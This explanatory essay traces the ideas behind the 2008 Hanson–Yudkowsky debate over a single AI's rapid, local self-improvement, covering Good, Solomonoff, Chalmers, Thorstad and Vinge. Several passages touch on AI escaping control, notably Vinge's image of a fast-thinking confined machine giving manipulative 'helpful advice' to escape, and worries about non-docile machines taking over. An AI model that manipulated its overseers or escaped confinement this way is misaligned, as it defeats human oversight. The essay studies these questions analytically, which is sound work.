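# Where the two sides of the 2008 foom debate came from: intelligence explosion and growth modes, 1965–2008

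## The 2008 debate and the writers behind it

In November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog Overcoming Bias over whether one artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world. Carl Shulman and James Miller contributed guest posts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, collected the posts in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was the participants' slang for the disputed event, in which a single machine or project would suddenly go from weak to overwhelmingly powerful.

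Yudkowsky thought the leap likely enough to plan for. Once an AI could understand and rewrite its own design, he argued, each improvement would make it better at finding the next, and it might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in weeks. The outcome would then depend on the AI's goals. Hanson also expected machine intelligence to transform the economy quickly, but through the work of many developers. Their improvements would spread through leaks, sales and copying, so the whole economy would speed up and no single project would take it over.

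Hanson opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary firm, UberTool. Its engineers work on tools that help improve other tools, keep the results to themselves, and repeat the process until their costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team in the 1960s built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system as part of a plan to use better tools to make better tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without displacing any competitors. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

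Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. Engelbart's tools improved while the brains using them stayed the same, whereas a self-improving AI would upgrade the thing doing the upgrading. He looked to the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence for precedents. Engelbart's story is evidence against the idea that a clever head start is enough, but it is a single case and doesn't show what happens when the designer can itself be redesigned.

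By 18 November Hanson had listed what he and Yudkowsky seemed to agree on. They both expected machine intelligence to bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, thought it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and believed someone should be working out how to make it friendly. They differed modestly over which kind would come first. Hanson thought it would probably be uploads, which are working computer copies of particular human brains, and Yudkowsky thought it would probably be an AI that programmers wrote by hand. They disagreed much more about the chance that one hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it above 10%, though Yudkowsky mostly made qualitative predictions.

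### What "singularity" runs together

The older word for the subject of this debate was "singularity", a loose name for a coming break in history caused by technology. It combines three issues that are better kept apart: whether machines will surpass us, how fast, and whether the gains will be concentrated in one place or spread through the economy.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed little about whether machines would surpass humans. The encyclopedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* quotes a statement in which Hanson calls it plausible that machines will "eventually be better at pretty much all" mental tasks, and accepts that they may greatly raise the rate of economic growth. He did not accept a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes in a few weeks from losing to a single human to beating everyone. Late in the 2008 debate, he also named locality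 as the real point of disagreement.

The speed of an intelligence explosion affects whether it stays local but does not determine it. Yudkowsky described the future he took Hanson to believe in as a large population of specialised AIs that trade knowledge and skills, and whose whole economy takes off together. That would be very fast but not at all local. A local explosion could also take longer than a week, and Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if a foom lasted two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of. A slower rise gives rivals more time to copy the leader or stop it, but a secret can last longer than a week, and a fast technology can still leak.

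Yudkowsky had complained about the word "singularity" before. "Three Major Singularity Schools" (Yudkowsky, 2007) distinguishes three views: that technological change accelerates along predictable curves, that nobody can foresee a world run by smarter minds, and that minds will improve themselves in a feedback loop, the intelligence explosion. He observed that the mild versions support one another but the strong versions tend to conflict. For example, a person cannot both predict what 2099 will be like and hold that the future is unknowable. The classification is useful, but none of the schools is defined by whether the gains stay inside one project, which became the main point of disagreement a year later.

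### Steady doubling and shrinking doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every period, so its doubling time stays the same however large it gets. Yudkowsky used the familiar example of compound interest in the debate. If an investor spends a bond's interest, total earnings rise in a straight line, but if the investor uses the interest to buy more bonds, the holding *y* grows at a rate proportional to its size: dy/dt = m·y, with the solution y = e^(mt) for a holding that starts at 1.

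In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate itself rises with size. The simplest equation is dy/dt = m·y², and under it each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Suppose that two quantities both start at 1 and both need ten years for their first doubling:

| Size | Year reached if every doubling takes 10 years | Year reached if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
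| 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 15 |
| 8 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 16 | 40 | 18.75 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 19.98 |

The shrinking intervals, 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, add up to 20, so the formula gives an infinite size in year 20. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the curve means only that growth keeps speeding up until something left out of the equation, such as the limits of the hardware, stops it. Both quantities are 2 in year 10, so someone who had only the readings for years 0 and 10 could not tell which process was under way.

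Hanson saw history as exponential growth with rare jumps to a shorter doubling time. He estimated from earlier jumps that the next one might cut the world economy's doubling time to between a week and a month; in the debate, Yudkowsky put the doubling time at that point at sixteen years. Yudkowsky objected that the past curves all came from human brains that had stayed the same while their knowledge grew. If the products of research began doing the research, he argued, progress would feed back into itself. He illustrated this with the equation dy/dt = e^y, whose solution goes to infinity at a finite date, though he said he did not mean the infinity literally. He thought this kind of improvement should either peter out or explode, because a smooth, gentle rise would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

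Hanson found this mathematics unpersuasive. He argued that dozens of factors in a real economy speed one another up, and the combined result is usually still exponential growth. Anyone who picks two factors that help each other, and leaves out the rest along with diminishing returns, can build a model that predicts explosive growth. His objection seems right, because the equations depend on an assumption about returns to self-improvement, and in 2008 nobody had a self-improving AI on which to measure those returns. But the same lack of data also weakens any confident claim that past exponential growth would continue.

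Growth can be very fast without being faster than exponential. On 10 December Hanson estimated that a one-week takeover would require capability to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or some sixty doublings. Exponential growth with a doubling time of about three hours would achieve this. Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected programmers to need some years to bring an AI to the critical point. He thought it would then improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had molecular nanotechnology, meaning machinery that builds things molecule by molecule, and by further orders of magnitude afterwards.

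### The Extropians, and two careers

Both men had worked out much of this in the same small circle. The philosopher Max More had started the magazine *Extropy* in the late 1980s for people who hoped that technology would lengthen human life and raise human intelligence. Scientists, programmers and science-fiction writers argued about nanotechnology, uploads and the singularity on Extropians, an email list that grew up around the magazine. Even there, "singularity" had no fixed meaning. Yudkowsky recalled that an old Extropian FAQ defined it as the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow.

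Hanson first studied physics, taking a bachelor's degree at the University of California, Irvine, in 1981. In 1984 he received two master's degrees from the University of Chicago, in physics and in the conceptual foundations of science, according to Closer to Truth's *Robin Hanson*. He worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, according to Reason's *Robin Hanson*. His own web page, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists Lockheed and NASA as his employers during nine years as a research programmer. In his spare time he was developing prediction markets, in which people bet on disputed questions so that the prices show what the bettors collectively believe. He published an article on the idea in *Extropy* in 1991, according to Reboil's *Robin Hanson*, and others on uploads followed. He then moved to social science, finishing a doctorate at the California Institute of Technology in 1997, and went on to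 teach economics at George Mason University in Virginia.

Yudkowsky had no such credentials. He never attended college, as the science journalist John Horgan notes in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and he joined the Extropians list as a teenager. In 1998, when Yudkowsky was still in his teens, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's concept of the singularity. Thirteen accepted, among them More, Yudkowsky and Hanson himself. Vinge replied, and the discussion continued on the Extropians list, open to anyone, from 6 to 20 September. Hanson explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that talk about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough for real criticism. He and Yudkowsky stated much of their later disagreement in that 1998 exchange.

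The Singularity Institute, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013, was Yudkowsky's brainchild and was founded in 2000, according to Haggstrom (2013), writing about the debate book. Yudkowsky's views changed a good deal in these years, and he says on his website that everything he produced in 2002 or earlier is "completely obsolete". The early texts are therefore good evidence of where his ideas came from, but not of what he believed in 2008.

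Overcoming Bias began in 2006 as a group blog about errors of judgement, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were its main writers. Both believed that two rational people who know each other's opinions should not agree to disagree. A persistent disagreement meant that one of them was making a mistake, which they ought to be able to find. This belief helps to explain why the foom debate ran to so many posts.

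Hanson's and Yudkowsky's methods reflected their training. Hanson described his style as applying standard methods to unusual topics. He used economists' concepts for studying growth and innovation because thousands of researchers had tested them on other cases. Yudkowsky relied on concepts of his own, chiefly "optimization", the power to hit a small target in a very large space of possibilities. At a conference in Oxford before the debate, Hanson suggested checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves. Yudkowsky later admitted that it had never occurred to him that his view ought to produce numbers. Hanson thought concepts with no record of use elsewhere were a poor basis for such an extreme forecast. Yudkowsky replied that economic models leave out the inner workings of minds, so they couldn't help predict what would happen once somebody redesigned those workings.

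### The main texts, 1965 to mid-2008

- 1965: I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", with which Yudkowsky later opened his own technical report on the intelligence explosion.
- 1993: Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity".
- 1994: Hanson, "If Uploads Come First", in *Extropy*.
- 1998: the comments on Vinge that Hanson collected, with Vinge's reply.
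- 1998, revised in 2000: Hanson, "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes".
- 2001: Yudkowsky, *Creating Friendly AI*, on giving a self-improving machine benevolent goals.
- 2002: Yudkowsky, "Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", a book chapter that reached print some years later.
- 2004: Yudkowsky, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, on which goals a Friendly AI should have.
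- 2006: Nick Bostrom, "What is a Singleton?", on a world with a single decision-making agency at the top.
- September 2007: Yudkowsky, "Three Major Singularity Schools".
- June 2008: Hanson, "Economics of the Singularity", in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, and a blog post, "Outside View of the Singularity", on 20 June.
- 23 June 2008: Yudkowsky's reply, "Optimization and the Singularity", and Hanson's answer to it the same day, "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism".

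## Good's intelligence explosion

Yudkowsky's side of the debate started from an argument by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. It takes up three sentences of Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Laid out as steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
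2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

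Step 3 leaves out some reasoning, which the philosopher David Chalmers supplied in *The Singularity* (2010). If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can't be better than the best machine humans are able to design. But it surpasses humans at design, so it can design a machine better than that, and therefore better than itself. Step 4 also requires each later machine to design a better one, and the gains to add up to something large. Good gave no argument for that.

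The proviso in step 5 limits only the claim about the last invention, so a machine that was not docile could still set off the explosion. Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage usually drop the proviso, and Chalmers and Yudkowsky end their quotations just before it. Good had put the worry more bluntly in a 1959 IBM research report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*. He wrote that the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

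The idea predates 1965. Turing said in a 1951 lecture that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and might eventually take control. Good cited three of his own earlier pieces, from 1951, 1959 and 1962. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had talked of technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Vernor Vinge, who quotes Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), thought von Neumann still had ordinary progress in mind.

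### Survival, cost and the brain

Good's paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", but offers little support for it. Good expected such machines to create social problems, but thought the machines might solve those problems along with the ones "created by microbes and men", and so give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He also allowed that the human race might become redundant, and said it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, so his overall position is a good deal weaker than his opening sentence.

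An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100,000 million to the world. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". Simulating a whole brain at ten dollars per artificial neuron might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would invest more than a thousandth of a keynes, or £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise until the machine had been built.

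Good's main argument begins only once an ultraintelligent machine exists, so his remark about the cost of building one matters. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He offered no evidence for the factor of two.

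Most of the paper is about the brain. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that fire together for perhaps half a second and suppress activity in the rest of the cortex. Good added that when an assembly tires and breaks up, smaller and more tightly connected groups within it keep firing, typically for about ten seconds. These "subassemblies" help determine which assembly fires next. Good's example was A. C. Aitken, who could recite several hundred digits of pi. If Aitken had one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9, the last digit spoken could not determine the next, since a 4, for instance, is followed by different digits in different places. But as long as no run of six digits recurred in the stretch he knew, the subassemblies still active from the last six digits would be enough to determine the next one.

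Good meant the theory as a guide to building the first machine. He expected a very large artificial neural network whose many parts would work at once, perhaps linked by miniature radio transmitters. It would use an ordinary computer and learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does. The explosion doesn't depend on these details, because machines would design all the later machines, on principles Good declined to guess.

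Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not appear within the twentieth century, but none did. This doesn't affect his conditional argument, which concerns what happens after such a machine is built. It shows, however, that he underestimated how hard it would be to build the first one, and it is a reason to be wary of his guess that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as human-level intelligence.

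### Whether the improvements run away

Many people have since doubted the intelligence explosion that Good called unquestionable, as Yudkowsky (2013) noted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The table below starts with a machine of intelligence 100 that designs a successor 10% better. In the middle column, each percentage gain is half the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), a case Chalmers considers. In the right-hand column, every gain is 10%.

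| Generation | Each gain half the last | Every gain 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115.5 | 121 |
| 5 | 120.6 | 161 |
| 10 | 121.3 | 259 |
| 50 | 121.4 | 11,739 |

Each machine in the middle column designs a better one, and this continues forever, so Good's third step holds in every generation, but none ever reaches 122. The explosion therefore also requires a premise about how large the gains are.

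Mathematicians would usually write the question as a growth equation, dI/dt = c·I^k, where *I* is intelligence and starts at 1. The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *k* measures how strongly a gain in intelligence speeds up further gains. If k = 1, growth is exponential. For any other k, the solution is I = [1 + (1 − k)ct]^(1/(1 − k)), which becomes infinite at time 1/((k − 1)c) if k is above 1. Every case in the next table starts growing at 10% a year.

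| k | Form of growth | Time to a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a straight line | 9,990 years |
| 0.5 | percentage rate keeps falling | about 612 years |
| 1 | exponential | 69 years |
| 1.5 | infinite in year 20 | 19.4 years |
| 2 | infinite in year 10 | 9.99 years |

When k is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls, but growth never stops. A ceiling like the one in the first table requires returns to fall to zero at some finite level, which no value of k produces.

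The exponent k combines two effects. If a machine's output of design work rises as I^a, and the work needed for one more unit of intelligence rises as I^b, then k = a − b. Growth can therefore run away even if improvements keep getting harder (b > 0), as long as a exceeds 1 + b. Neither evidence that each step is harder than the last nor evidence that smarter machines are better designers is enough on its own to settle whether Good was right.

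### Solomonoff's infinity point

Ray Solomonoff published the first worked model twenty years after Good's paper. According to Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (2026), he had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where artificial intelligence got its name and had invented algorithmic probability, a mathematical theory of prediction. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he asked what would happen once machines as able as human computer scientists began helping to make computers cheaper.

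The model has two equations. Let *c* now stand for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with its size at the start set to 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and *R* the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then:

- dc/dt = R·x. The community grows by whatever the money buys.
- d(ln x)/dt = A·c. The larger the community, the faster computing gets cheaper.

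Solomonoff assumed that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every four years with a community of size 1, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Dividing the second equation by the first and integrating gives x in terms of c, and substituting that into the first gives dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, this becomes the k = 2 case once c is large, and c becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive R.

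That date depends little on money. If R is 1, meaning a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community, the infinity point comes after 4.62 years. With a tenth of the spending it comes after 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, after 21.51. Solomonoff guessed that in forty years, about 2025, ten thousand human-equivalent machines would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year from then would bring the infinity point about 11 years later.

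He did not take the infinity literally, and settled for a hundredfold growth in the community over those 11 years. He acknowledged that the model had a weak point. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and he had only a "faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow those already in sight. The second equation also assumes that twice as many researchers always make costs fall twice as fast. If progress gets harder as computers improve, A should shrink, but the model holds it constant.

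Solomonoff's equations also do not quite model Good's process, because their machines become more numerous and cheaper to run but not more intelligent. When Anders Sandberg reviewed the mathematical models of technological speed-up in 2010, he still found a notable lack of any that covered an intelligence explosion.

### Speed and place

Good gives no length of time in any of his premises. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and replies that such a machine could still "gradually" improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers treats faster thinking and better thinking as logically independent. Each generation of machines might be cleverer than the last but take just as long to build, or it might be faster but no cleverer. If each generation is 10% cleverer and twice as fast, and the first takes two years, the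 next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, so an unlimited number of generations would fit into four years.

Yudkowsky's account of the first nuclear reactor shows how much delays affect the speed of growth. In Enrico Fermi's pile of uranium and graphite at Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons, which fission releases immediately, had alone given the same 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. For a self-improving machine, the delay depends on whether the next gain needs only new software or a new chip factory.

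Good's premises also leave open where the explosion happens. One machine could design its own successors in secret, or many laboratories could build on one another's designs, and either would satisfy all five steps. Solomonoff's model describes the second case, since its *c* covers a whole profession. Solomonoff also observed that the first trained machine would be expensive and the next one cheap, because one machine's memory can be copied into another. Copying would help the owner expand, but it would equally help anyone who bought or stole a copy. A person could therefore accept everything in Good's paragraph and take either side in the 2008 debate.

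### Chalmers's reconstruction

Chalmers wanted a version in which a sceptic would have to name the premise that fails. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
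3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.

All three include the condition "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, shortages of resources, a lack of interest in building such machines, and active efforts to prevent people from building them. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were lack of motivation and deliberate prevention. The timescales are loose enough that the conclusion could be true without anything like foom.

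The second premise replaces Good's remark about doubling the cost. Engineers can usually improve a program or a learning method soon after they get it to work, so whatever method first produces AI should soon produce something better. Chalmers noted that brain emulation is an exception, because copying a human brain more accurately does not make the copy any cleverer. Emulation would need to be combined with another method to get beyond human level.

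His third premise rests on what he called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good's fourth step lacks this premise, which puts machines in the right-hand column of the first table. The thesis doesn't have to hold forever, because if AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, 49 successive gains of 10% are enough to reach it.

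As evidence, Chalmers compared Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their design ability was fairly small, yet Turing helped to produce the computer and the average person would have produced nothing of importance. He added that even if gains in intelligence did shrink, a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking increases approaches a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) that his definitions rule this out, because each machine in the series must be more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. That is correct, but the difficulty then lies in showing that such a series will exist. Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce vast gains in intelligence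 anyway. Chalmers replied that IQ scores rising at three points a decade would add only 90 points in 300 years, and that Hanson had given no reason to expect cultural development to speed up so much.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest attack on the proportionality thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Hanson had already argued in 1998 that easy gains come first, and Thorstad adds data. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Chip-makers kept up Moore's law, with capacity doubling about every two years, from 1971 to 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold over that period. Thorstad holds that productivity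 falls because of the problems, not the people working on them, so it would fall for artificial researchers too.

He also thinks the Turing example proves little. It is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. And it concerns a talent for design, which is not the same as intelligence, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent but did not design computers.

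These criticisms of Chalmers's evidence seem right, but the chip figures weaken the case for an explosion less than they appear to. Thorstad uses them against Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that improvement has been getting easier, in the sense that each additional unit of capacity takes less effort than the last. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies both capacity and the amount added each year by about three million. Eighteen times the effort therefore produced about three million times the yearly gain. Although each doubling took more effort, each unit took far less, as Bostrom had said. If research effort grew in proportion to capacity, these numbers would imply a k of about 1.8 for hardware, well inside the runaway range.

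Thorstad is more convincing when he denies that intelligence grows as fast as hardware. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If design ability rises that slowly, the growing difficulty of each doubling eventually outpaces it, and the process slows down.

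But whether progress is linear depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means expected odds of about ten to one, and every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so steady progress in ratings is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had warned that for any measure of intelligence on which his argument works, there is a rescaled one on which it fails. Neither chess ratings nor transistor counts measure the relevant quantity, which is how much faster a better machine can produce the next improvement.

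Thorstad also raises bottlenecks as an objection. If engineers make nine-tenths of a process infinitely fast but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process runs only ten times faster. A commenter on Riley Harris's summary of the paper (2024) replied that intelligent search finds ways around bottlenecks. It sometimes does, but it can't when every route includes the same slow step.

In the same discussion, the AI forecaster Jaime Sevilla pointed to standard economic models of innovation. In these models, ideas get harder to find, but growth is still hyperbolic if AI can do most useful work and the proceeds can buy more AI workers. Thorstad answered that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He said they were one of five reasons for doubt, and that the burden was on believers to overcome them. He also said that his subject was machine intelligence, not the economy. The first answer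 is fair, but the second is weaker because the models show how a feedback loop can overcome diminishing returns, which applies to AI research as well as to general output.

Thorstad argues against a fast, sustained rise in intelligence of several orders of magnitude. Smaller claims are easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* judges the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could change what AI systems can do quickly enough to matter for safety. Even if the gains shrink until intelligence levels off, the total rise can be large when the first gain is large. A machine that doubles its intelligence in the first round, and whose percentage gain halves in each round after that, levels off at nearly five times its starting point.

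## Vinge's singularity and the limits of prediction

Good's argument ends with machines that far surpass human intelligence. Vernor Vinge argued that anyone trying to predict the world after that could know almost nothing about it. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University and had sold his first science-fiction story in 1964, so he came to the problem partly as a storyteller. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He explained that the future would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

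In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" to a short opinion piece that *Omni* magazine published in January 1983. In physics, a singularity is a place where the equations stop giving usable answers, such as the centre of a black hole. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought science-fiction writers had already run into this problem, because anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

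Science fiction writers' trouble setting stories after the singularity is weaker evidence that the period can't be predicted than it looks. A novel needs particular people doing particular things, and a writer who can't imagine those may still be able to say a good deal about the period in general.

### The 1993 essay

Vinge gave the full argument in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA. "The Coming Technological Singularity", which also circulates as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), begins with the forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes from 2003, published with the essay in Vinge's *Technological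 Singularity* (2013), he still thought the range reasonable.

Good had written only about machines. Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence:

- Programmers might build a computer that is superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up".
- People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

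Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. But he also said that the first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and in 2003 he added that the fourth did too, indirectly. The four routes therefore give less assurance than four independent ones would, because a stall in hardware progress could block them all.

Vinge called the third route "intelligence amplification" and thought it was probably much easier than building an AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a human mind. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. He proposed chess tournaments for teams of people and computers, and interfaces that would let people use the network away from their desks. Engelbart had much the same plan in the 1960s. Yudkowsky objected to that example because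 better tools leave the user's brain unchanged, and his objection also applies to most of the projects on Vinge's list.

Vinge explained why progress would speed up by comparing three ways of solving problems. Natural selection can test a design only by letting real animals live or die, so the world "acts as its own simulator". People can simulate a plan's consequences in their heads, so they can solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection can. Machines that ran such simulations much faster would, in his view, differ from people as much as people differ from the lower animals.

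The comparison explains the speed, which Good's argument did not. But a simulation saves time only when whoever runs it already knows the relevant rules. If nobody knows how a new drug affects the liver, a faster computer does not remove the need for a trial. The comparison gives a reason to expect a jump in speed but does not show its size, which Hanson and others disputed in 1998. Vinge's 2003 notes name the two extremes. In a "hard takeoff" the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and in a "soft takeoff" it takes decades, or perhaps more than a century.

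Vinge also distinguished faster minds from better ones. A mind of human quality that ran much faster would be "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he found it hard to say what. He asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running very fast, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight. His claim that the future would be unknowable depends on the strong kind, because members of a society of very fast human minds would still want and fear recognisable things, even if the society might be impossible to keep up with.

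Vinge doubted that people could stay in control of even a weakly superhuman machine. Good had hoped for a docile machine, and the engineer Eric Drexler had suggested confining superhuman machines and examining their results safely. Vinge imagined a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. For each day that passed outside, the prisoner would have more than 2,700 years to devise "helpful advice" that led to an escape. He thought that building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would make it less capable and competitors would build the unrestricted version.

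Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. He wrote in 2003 that the best argument against it was that programmers might be unable to organise powerful hardware into a superhuman mind. In 1998 he had expressed this possibility as a half-joking law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each thousandfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount of useful ability. Vinge did not claim that the law was true, but Thorstad later cited results that follow the same pattern, in which exponential increases in computing power brought linear gains.

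### Several claims under one name

In the comments on Vinge that Hanson collected in 1998, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three ideas that people called "the singularity". "Verticality" meant that technological progress would become extremely fast. "Superintelligence" meant that minds far beyond the human level would come into existence. "Unpredictability" meant that beyond some point, people today could know almost nothing about what would happen. Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If only the first two came true, it would be unclear whether there had been no singularity or one that Vinge had misdescribed.

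Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but the distinctions affect the argument because one claim can be true while another is false. He thought advanced nanotechnology without superintelligence would bring very fast progress by today's standards but no singularity, since designing complex machines and medical instruments would still take years. Superintelligence might also arrive and change the world slowly. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, observed that most people already cannot predict where technology is going, so for them the horizon had arrived without any superhuman minds. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it makes clear that the limit depends on the observer.

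Anders Sandberg had his own list of three versions of the singularity, which the Australian writer Damien Broderick reported in the same collection. In the "Transcension", people become something more than human through augmentation or uploading. At the "Inflexion Point", progress is fastest and begins to slow. The "Wall", or prediction horizon, is the date after which events become too strange to foresee. Only the Wall corresponds closely to one of Bostrom's three claims. The Inflexion Point implies a slowdown, which the others do not. Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version because it encouraged people to treat the future as destiny and stop asking questions about it.

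Vinge replied that the Wall was part of what he had wanted to convey. He used "singularity" to mean a place where a simple, smooth model fails and people need a more complicated one. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, and he agreed with another commentator, Peter McCluskey, that the word's greatest weakness was that it suggested something would. Vinge's singularity therefore differs from the infinity point in Solomonoff's equations.

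### Goldfish and insects

Vinge made the unknowability claim most boldly in a *Wired* interview that Kelly put online in *Singular Visionary* (2010). He said he called it the singularity because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". He also thought the singularity might explain the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe. Perhaps those civilisations had become so weird that nobody could interact with them.

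Supporters of the claim usually argued by analogy that people would understand posthumans, the superhuman minds of that future, no better than goldfish understand people. Hanson objected that this analogy assumes a single scale of intelligence on which each creature baffles those well below it. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought. People have a general language, and theories of logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a vast range of claims, and narrow ones. Once a mind is general, its ability to understand the nature of another mind depends mostly on how much it knows about minds. He added that some very stupid computer programs can follow almost anything if a person explains it in enough detail.

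Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, made a similar argument from computer science. A universal computer can in principle do any calculation that another computer can. People seem able to work as universal computers, so the gap between a person and a superhuman mind might resemble the gap between a machine with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, rather than the gap between a computer and a wristwatch.

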